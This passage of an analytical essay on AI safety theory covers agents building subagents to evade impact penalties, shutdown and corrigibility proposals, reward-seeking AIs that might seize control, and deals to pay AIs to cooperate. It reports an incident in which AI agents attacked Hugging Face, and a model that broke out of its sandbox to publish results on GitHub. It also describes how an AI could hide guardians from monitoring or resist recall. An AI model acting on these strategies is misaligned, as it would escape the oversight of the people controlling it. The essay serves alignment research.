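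Turner's inequality still holds here, but it protects people only if the penalty registers every increase in V_R, and in this case it can miss some. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the trouble comes from agents restricting their own future actions. The problem had persisted through many improvements, which he took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the others. He still expected that a better design might solve it. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was less hopeful about using the method on very capable AI. Even if designers could reliably control how much impact an AI had, he said, competition would push companies to allow too much. It is still an open question whether any penalty of this kind can work on an agent that builds subagents.

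### Why a rule against subagents is hard to write

A ban on building subagents would be simpler, but it would need a definition of "subagent". *The subagent problem is really hard* asks whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. The grid example has a similar difficulty, because the robot could replace its subagent with a rolling boulder. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and a subagent with a fixed program is not obviously different from the boulder.

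Armstrong's best attempt at defining a subagent was something that plans and reacts to events. If a meteor were heading for Earth, for example, a subagent would deflect it. But an AI that knew the definition would build subagents that did not react in the way the definition described. A cleverer rule might do more harm than having no rule. *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) considers forbidding anything an AI has made from having much influence if the AI itself stops. The AI would then have a reason to build powerful subagents that carefully undo their own work if anyone destroys the AI.

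Limits on effort fail in much the same way. An AI given a fixed amount of computing for a job can use some of it to create a subagent that has no such limit. An AI on a sealed computer could plan to create an unconfined copy of itself. One reader suggested banning only superintelligent subagents, which seemed easier than banning all subagents. Armstrong asked how that would work, since the AI would most want to build a superintelligence with the same aims and no restrictions.

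A commenter on the grid example asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. People answer such questions with complicated rules about age and supervision, and the commenter doubted that a short formula could replace them. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. However, those environments did not contain agents clever enough to build a subagent.

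A ban on building new systems would also not cover recruiting existing ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have obeyed a rule against creating subagents and still organised the attack.

### Passing on the willingness to stop

Designers could allow subagents but require them to be as easy to correct as their maker. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or switch it off, and that creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

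They then test a design that almost works. The agent has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards a safe shutdown, U_S. A correction added to U_S makes the agent expect the same score whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, as in Holtman's later remedy for the car-factory agent.

In their example, the agent is about to start a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U_N is 100 if the software makes the machines stop when someone presses the button. Leaving that feature out saves a little time, so U_N is then 100.01. If someone does press the button, U_S is 0 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they keep going. The correction is the expected U_N without a press, minus the expected U_S with one:

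- With the feature, the correction is 100, and the agent's score after a press is 0 + 100 = 100.
- Without it, the correction is 1,100.01, and the score after a press is −1,000 + 1,100.01 = 100.01.

The agent leaves the shutdown feature out of the machines it builds. It will shut down when told to, but it will not give up anything, however small, to make its machines do the same, because the correction that compensates it grows with the harm they do by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between asking an agent to pursue its normal goal fully until someone presses the button and asking it to spend effort on keeping its creations easy to stop. Telling it to keep them easy to stop no matter what it must sacrifice would not help, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

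The forum post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* addresses the same problem, that an agent might create "child agents" that would resist shutdown. It proposes building the AI from two parts, one for each goal, that must agree on every action. The part whose goal covers the time after a shutdown could then block the AI from building anything that would not shut down.

Several recent papers set this requirement aside. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control its own shutdown button, but he notes that his definition of the problem is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers new subagents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise excludes the preservation of safety measures from its scope. In a forum exchange, someone argued, as a partial answer, that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown can most easily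 make new agents by copying itself, and that exact copies won't resist either. That is reassuring about an agent that wants more workers like itself, but a core needs guardians that act when it does not, so it has a reason to build something unlike itself.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) covers agents that create other agents. Nayebi replaces the single reward with five scores, weighted so that each safety score outranks the task. In order, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact (through a version of Turner's penalty) and doing the task. If training produces these scores with only small errors, the chance that the agent breaks a safety rule within a fixed number of steps stays below a known limit.

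The proof assumes that creating a subagent is a labelled action, "spawn", and that every new agent inherits the same five scores unchanged. Those assumptions could suit a company whose software controls how its agents start new ones, but not the robot on the grid, which assembles its subagent from loose parts through ordinary movements.

Nayebi also considers the case without inheritance and shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic if a certain computer program finishes running, and otherwise sits idle. Predicting the agent's behaviour would mean predicting whether the program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that in every case. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a guardian may have to work for centuries.

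### What a quiet core's records would show

These results are about penalties that designers impose, and nobody penalises the core for acting. The robot builds a subagent to get round a restriction, whereas the core would build guardians because it expects them to protect its reward. Armstrong's examples therefore don't make it any more likely that the core would build guardians. But they do undermine the conclusion that the building's owners might draw from watching the core sit still, which is that it won't build systems that act.

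Suppose the owners log the core's electricity use, its network traffic and every command it sends. Once the guardians are in place, all three could be close to zero, and they would be the same whether the guardians had stopped at the sensor cabinet or also taken over a power station. If the core then lost the ability to give its guardians orders, its measured power would fall further, as the robot's did, but the guardians would keep operating.

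Armstrong's most extreme example is close to this arrangement. He imagines the original agent sealed in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent has promised to obey the agent's orders in certain circumstances that will never occur, and the agent never says anything. The pair has little power by the penalty's measure, although the subagent is really the original agent with fewer restrictions. A commenter in another forum discussion noted that an agent's best plan might be to create a subagent to protect it from interference while it "goes to sleep".

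An AI can even be passive by design. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an advanced AI the main goal of being turned off, so that it shuts itself down once it is capable enough. The paper warns that the AI must not achieve this by blowing up the world. If the goal also included *staying* off, the AI might have a reason to leave something running to stop people from switching it on again, even though the AI itself would be doing nothing.

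The older method, which compares the actual world with one in which the AI never started, would count the guardians' effects. But in Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI itself estimates the difference, and the owners could not trust an estimate from a core that had already falsified a sensor. They would have to look for the changes themselves, first by finding out why no technician has visited the building for a year.

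## Whether a passive core makes the rest of the world safer

A computer that does nothing doesn't itself endanger people outside the building, but their safety also depends on what it leaves running. There are four main possibilities for what that could be.

### Four outcomes for outsiders

In the best outcome, the core builds no guardians. Its passivity then protects people, because a technician can repair the sensor without resistance, and people suffer nothing worse than a badly heated building. The core might build no guardians if it seeks reward only over the next hour, if the hack disables its planner before it has built anything, or if it assesses every guardian it could build as unreliable.

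Guardians that defend a fixed perimeter would leave most people alone. The core's passivity helps a little, since an idle computer uses little power and gives its guardians less to supply and defend. But the perimeter stays fixed only if the guardians have a limited task or plan only for the short term, and if the owners eventually stop trying to get in.

If the guardians expand on the core's behalf, the core's passivity doesn't protect outsiders and may put them in more danger, because its fear of betrayal no longer limits the size of the force. Records of the core's own activity would show little, which could also delay the discovery that anything is wrong. This outcome requires guardians that have an open-ended goal, plan far ahead, lack strong scruples and are capable enough to overcome the people who resist them.

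Guardians that have drifted no longer serve the core, so whether the core is content makes no difference to outsiders. Some drift would help outsiders, for example if a guardian took pity on the cold tenants and let the technician in. Drift towards faster growth would harm them, but it could happen only if the change survived the guardians' checks on each other and the core was not alert enough to correct it.

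Whether passivity makes people safer therefore depends mostly on the first outcome, which people might bring about by giving the AI a secure reward before it builds anything.

### Paying the AI to cooperate

Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, gives three reasons why fitness-seekers should be easier to handle than schemers. Many are easy to satisfy, because developers can set a score to its maximum using almost no resources. They are also selfish, so an instance that cares only about its own reward would report another instance's misbehaviour if that earned it more reward than staying silent. And they are easy to notice, because an AI that cares only about its current task has to cheat now and has little reason to worry about being discovered later.

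Selfishness could also make guardians harder to build. Mallen notes that a reward-seeker that starts an unmonitored copy of itself has its own alignment problem. The copy probably believes nobody is scoring it, so it has no obvious reason to help the instance that launched it. He thinks the first instance could find a way around this, or the copy might help out of habit. If the guardians wanted reward for themselves, the building's owners could try to bribe one to reveal the others.

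In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said that an AI motivated to control one computer for even 30 seconds would cause small, strange failures, which would be excellent evidence. He added that if developers respond only by training the AI not to repeat them, it may learn that misbehaviour succeeds only on a scale too large for anyone to correct. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of per cent.

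*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes how developers could work out what to pay. They offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. They adjust the payment until the AI has no preference between the two. From then on, they make that payment after every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control. An AI with only cheap wants should then cooperate as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below:

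0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying

An AI that is 90 per cent confident in its developers would rebel only if it had at least about an 89 per cent chance of success. The arrangement fails if the AI is sure it can win, doesn't believe the promise, or also has wants that are hard to satisfy. In the last case, satisfying the easy wants could leave the ambitious ones to drive the AI's behaviour, although it would still be afraid of losing its rewards. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having any such preferences.

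The method works best on an AI whose wants start afresh with each task, because developers can then repeat the offer and honour it every time. They can't do that if the AI wants a single lasting thing, such as the post's example of permanent storage of its weights, which developers will either provide or not. The same is true of a core that wants its reading to stay at 1 for centuries. Developers could only ask it what it would accept, and it could only guess whether they would still be honouring the offer in a hundred years.

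### Bostrom's reward tokens

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an older version of such a deal, which Steven Byrnes quotes at length in a 2025 forum post, *Reward button alignment*. The designers generate a series of secret number sequences before they create the AI, then build it to value receiving them. The AI can't forge the sequences, so tampering with its own inputs gains it nothing. The designers hand over sequences at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and keep the rest where they can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to take them.

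The first token gives the AI 99 per cent of its maximum possible utility, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. If the maximum is 1, the AI has 0.99 after one token and 0.9999 after two. Bostrom supposes that rebelling always carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk.

Those numbers favor cooperation if a successful rebellion secures every token for ever and a failed one secures none. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, while cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first token alone. The margin is narrow if the AI expects no second token.

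The result depends on putting most of the value into the next token. In the following table, cooperation carries a 1 per cent risk of losing each token, and losing one token ends the supply. If each token provides a share f of the remaining utility, cooperation is worth 0.99f / (1 − 0.99(1 − f)).

| Share of remaining utility in each token | Value of cooperating | Value of rebelling at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
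| 99% | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 50% | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.908 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.497 | 0.980 |

A core that values all future years equally is close to the bottom row. It loses more from a small risk that recurs with every token than from a single larger risk taken now. People would have to reduce the risk to about 0.02 per cent per token to keep the AI in that row cooperative.

Bostrom saw that operators could change their minds, demand more work, fail to recognise that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. The AI might judge these risks greater than the risk of seizing the tokens. Byrnes adds that developers cannot simply give a modern AI a chosen utility function. He thinks they could get a similar effect through training, but that tokens would be only marginally better than a reward button on a wall.

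The comparison is simpler for an AI that cares only whether its reward is 0 or 1 and treats every other number as 0. It can't gain by inventing a larger reward, so it should leave control with people whenever:

P(reward = 1 if it seizes control) < P(reward = 1 if it does not)

People can lower the reward an AI expects from seizing control by catching attempts, and raise the reward it expects from not trying by never punishing an AI that has done nothing wrong. These aims can conflict. If people acted on only one alarm in six, they would seldom punish an innocent AI, but they would let most real attempts succeed. Strong encryption around the AI might make escape harder, but it would hide the AI's reasoning from the people checking it. An AI that thinks much faster than people might finish seizing control before anyone could respond.

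### When force becomes more reliable

That inequality doesn't include the resources needed to provide the reward. People are more willing to provide a reward that takes few resources, but the AI also has to consider whether they will keep providing it. As the AI becomes more capable, the left side rises towards certainty, while the right side still depends on people.

Once an AI can easily take what it wants and defend it, doing so is more reliable than trusting people to provide it, even if they would have. Mallen calls the result "outcome enforcement". Selfish instances could probably find a way to pool their efforts. Mallen shares some of the doubt that wanting reward on one short episode would directly motivate world takeover. He also suspects that AIs capable of takeover may no longer be fitness-seekers, but he considers the risk high if they are.

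Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about an AI whose developers connect its reward to a physical button. After they press the button a few times, the AI comes to want more presses. For a while, the developers could get a lot of useful work from it. They might give it $100,000 and promise to press the button once it has made $1 billion and they have spent a year checking for crimes. The plan fails when the AI becomes able to take the button or manipulate the people who press it. The AI would then want to stop anyone who could interfere with the button.

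Byrnes is unsure what such an AI would do next. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons connected to itself. In any case, people's long-term power would conflict with its goal, because they could destroy the buttons. On this reasoning, owners who can repair the sensor threaten the core even if they don't want to repair it. One commenter doubted that the AI would keep wanting the button, since human addicts often want to stop wanting their drug. Byrnes replied that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, and that his plan removes the competing desires first.

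The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that disliking effort would not make an AI safer. Its page *Can we just make it lazy?* describes a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and give it all the work, and argues that this person is no longer safe to be around. A companion page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, adds that an AI with no particular dislike of work might still find it about as easy to build the worker as to do the job.

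That argument assumes that the worker is easy to build and that its maker trusts it. Peter Salib's reasons for an AI to fear what it creates count against the second assumption. A lazy core might also ignore a remote threat, because even arranging a defence takes effort. But a core with a long horizon could have a reason to expand, however lazy it is. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues, much as Cohen does, that an AI with even one thing to defend until the end of time has a use for all the resources it can get.

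### The dispute over the July incident

Shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a July 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog asked whether such AIs threaten human existence. The post accepts that the agents seemed to want a high score on one task and had no long-term plan, which makes them less frightening than schemers. But it argues that more capable AIs with the same motive would still be a direct threat, because disempowering people would eventually be the surest way to get a high score. It also treats the attack as some evidence that AIs will take drastic steps that their training probably never rewarded.

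A commenter replied that score-seeking was a plausible explanation of the agents' behaviour, but that nobody had observed the motive. The commenter called the path from score-seeking to takeover a "coherent threat model" but said the incident did not establish it, especially since OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. The commenter was more worried about ordinary tasks. In another case OpenAI documented, a model told to post its results only to Slack spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then published them on GitHub.

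In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it somewhat reassuring that the system had not set its own high-level goals and "was just trying to cheat on a test". He still expected more such incidents.

The critics are right that the incident leaves most of the path to takeover untested. But it weakens one hope about passivity, that an AI with a small goal will use only small means. Nobody offered the agents a secure reward, so it is unknown whether one would have satisfied them.

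### A deal with a core that cannot answer

Suppose the owners discover the fixed sensor and offer the core a deal in which they install a second sensor to run the heating and leave the old one connected to the core for ever, still reading 1. This would cost them the price of a sensor. An alert core that trusted them might well accept.

If the hack has disabled the core's planner, the core can't accept the offer. A core that can still plan would have to get its guardians to honour the agreement, and a guardian with the outward goal of keeping the reading at 1 would judge the offer by its own estimates. Before the guardians existed, the owners' promise had to be better than an unguarded sensor or a risky attempt to defend it, but once they hold a power station, it has to be better than a defence that already works. The guardians could therefore reject an offer that the core would have accepted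 at the start.

A guardian with a narrow task, such as watching one cable, might lack the authority to make peace but have no reason to object to it. A guardian whose goals had drifted would have a different goal, and the owners would have to find out what it was.

Switching the core off might not help either. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that an AI that doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would turn it off as soon as they noticed a problem. That argument fails if the AI has left other systems running. The paper suggests counting a shutdown as safe only if the AI has created no remote subagents, but says this may be difficult to measure. If the guardians' goal includes the core receiving the reading, they would also have a reason to switch it back on.

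*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) considers an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If it wants a temporary shutdown, it might first set up cyber defences so that people cannot permanently disable it while it is off. An AI that wants to be off permanently has less reason to do this, because those defences would protect nothing it wants. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip-counting AI, it also can't keep checking whether it has succeeded. The passive core is more like the AI that wants a temporary shutdown, because the reward it wants has to keep arriving after it becomes passive.

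Vincent Conitzer warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that even an AI that wants to be permanently shut down might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it really had been shut down. He proposes putting the AI in a weak sandbox inside a strong one, with an off-button between them. An AI that became dangerously capable would break out of the weak sandbox and press the button before it could escape the strong one. Conitzer shows that this would work under assumptions he calls rather strong: developers anticipate every dangerous capability, the AI's abilities grow without large jumps, it presses the button at once, and people then stop building stronger AIs.

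### When a recall switch would survive

The core could build its guardians with a recall switch, a command that makes them all stop. If the switch still worked years later, people could reach an agreement with the core, and the core could carry it out by calling off the guardians. A core that feared betrayal by its guardians would have its own reason to include a switch, but anyone who captured the switch could leave the core undefended.

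Suppose, using invented figures, that a recall switch would stop half of all betrayals in time. If the guardians would otherwise have a 2 per cent chance of turning on the core each year, the switch removes a 1 per cent annual risk, so it is worth including if outsiders have less than a 1 per cent chance of capturing it each year. If the guardians' chance of turning is only 0.05 per cent, that limit falls to 0.025 per cent. The core therefore has the least reason to put a switch in its most loyal guardians, which are also the least likely to let a technician in.

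Outsiders would be safer if the guardians were designed to stop unless the core renewed their orders every month. People could then end the guarding by turning off the core, so the core would choose this design only if it saw its guardians as a greater threat than people. It would also have to stay alert enough to send the renewals.

The guardians would also have to avoid interfering with the switch. Thornley's result implies that a more patient agent will give up more to control its shutdown button, and a guardian that plans to protect the sensor for a thousand years is very patient. A guardian with a thirty-day task has much less to lose, so a recall is more likely to work on it. Every replacement must also have the switch, but the agent that Soares and colleagues studied would give up nothing to ensure that.

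There are some reasons to expect a recall to last longer than this suggests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the assumptions behind fears of shutdown resistance need more defence than they have had. A guardian that was once an ordinary language model might obey an order to stop simply because it was trained to follow instructions.

Goldstein and Robinson, like Salib, think an AI would worry about what it builds. They expect a shutdown-seeking AI to give its subagents the goal of shutting down, since that is a general way to make an agent safe. A core could likewise promise its guardians a shutdown once their work is done. But any guardian clever enough to reach its off-button early would press it and leave the sensor unprotected. That would be good for the owners, but it gives the core a reason to avoid the design.

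### People as the guardians

Under the owners' offer, people would guard the old sensor. They would keep it powered, replace its worn parts and turn away anyone who wanted to repair it. Human guardians can renegotiate when circumstances change, and they have no reason to take over a power station to protect one sensor. The core would not have to build its own guardians, so people would not have to recall any later.

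Whether the core would accept people's offer of protection depends on how long they can keep their promise. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they will break it, their protection is worth as much as the unguarded vault in the earlier illustration. On these figures, the core should take the offer unless it is more than about two-thirds sure that it can set up reliable guardians undetected. A weak AI would probably accept, but a very capable one probably would not.

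The rate at which people break their promise may also rise. The building could change hands, and the new owners might see no reason to pay for a sensor that does nothing. Mallen finds it hard to imagine that AIs with long-term aims would trust people to respect their interests after people had built far more powerful AI. Developers could make a promise more believable by first keeping many smaller ones and by setting up institutions that would outlast the company. A core might still prefer human guardians who could not change their minds. Byrnes suggests that an AI in its position might try to "domesticate" people into enthusiastic button-pressers.
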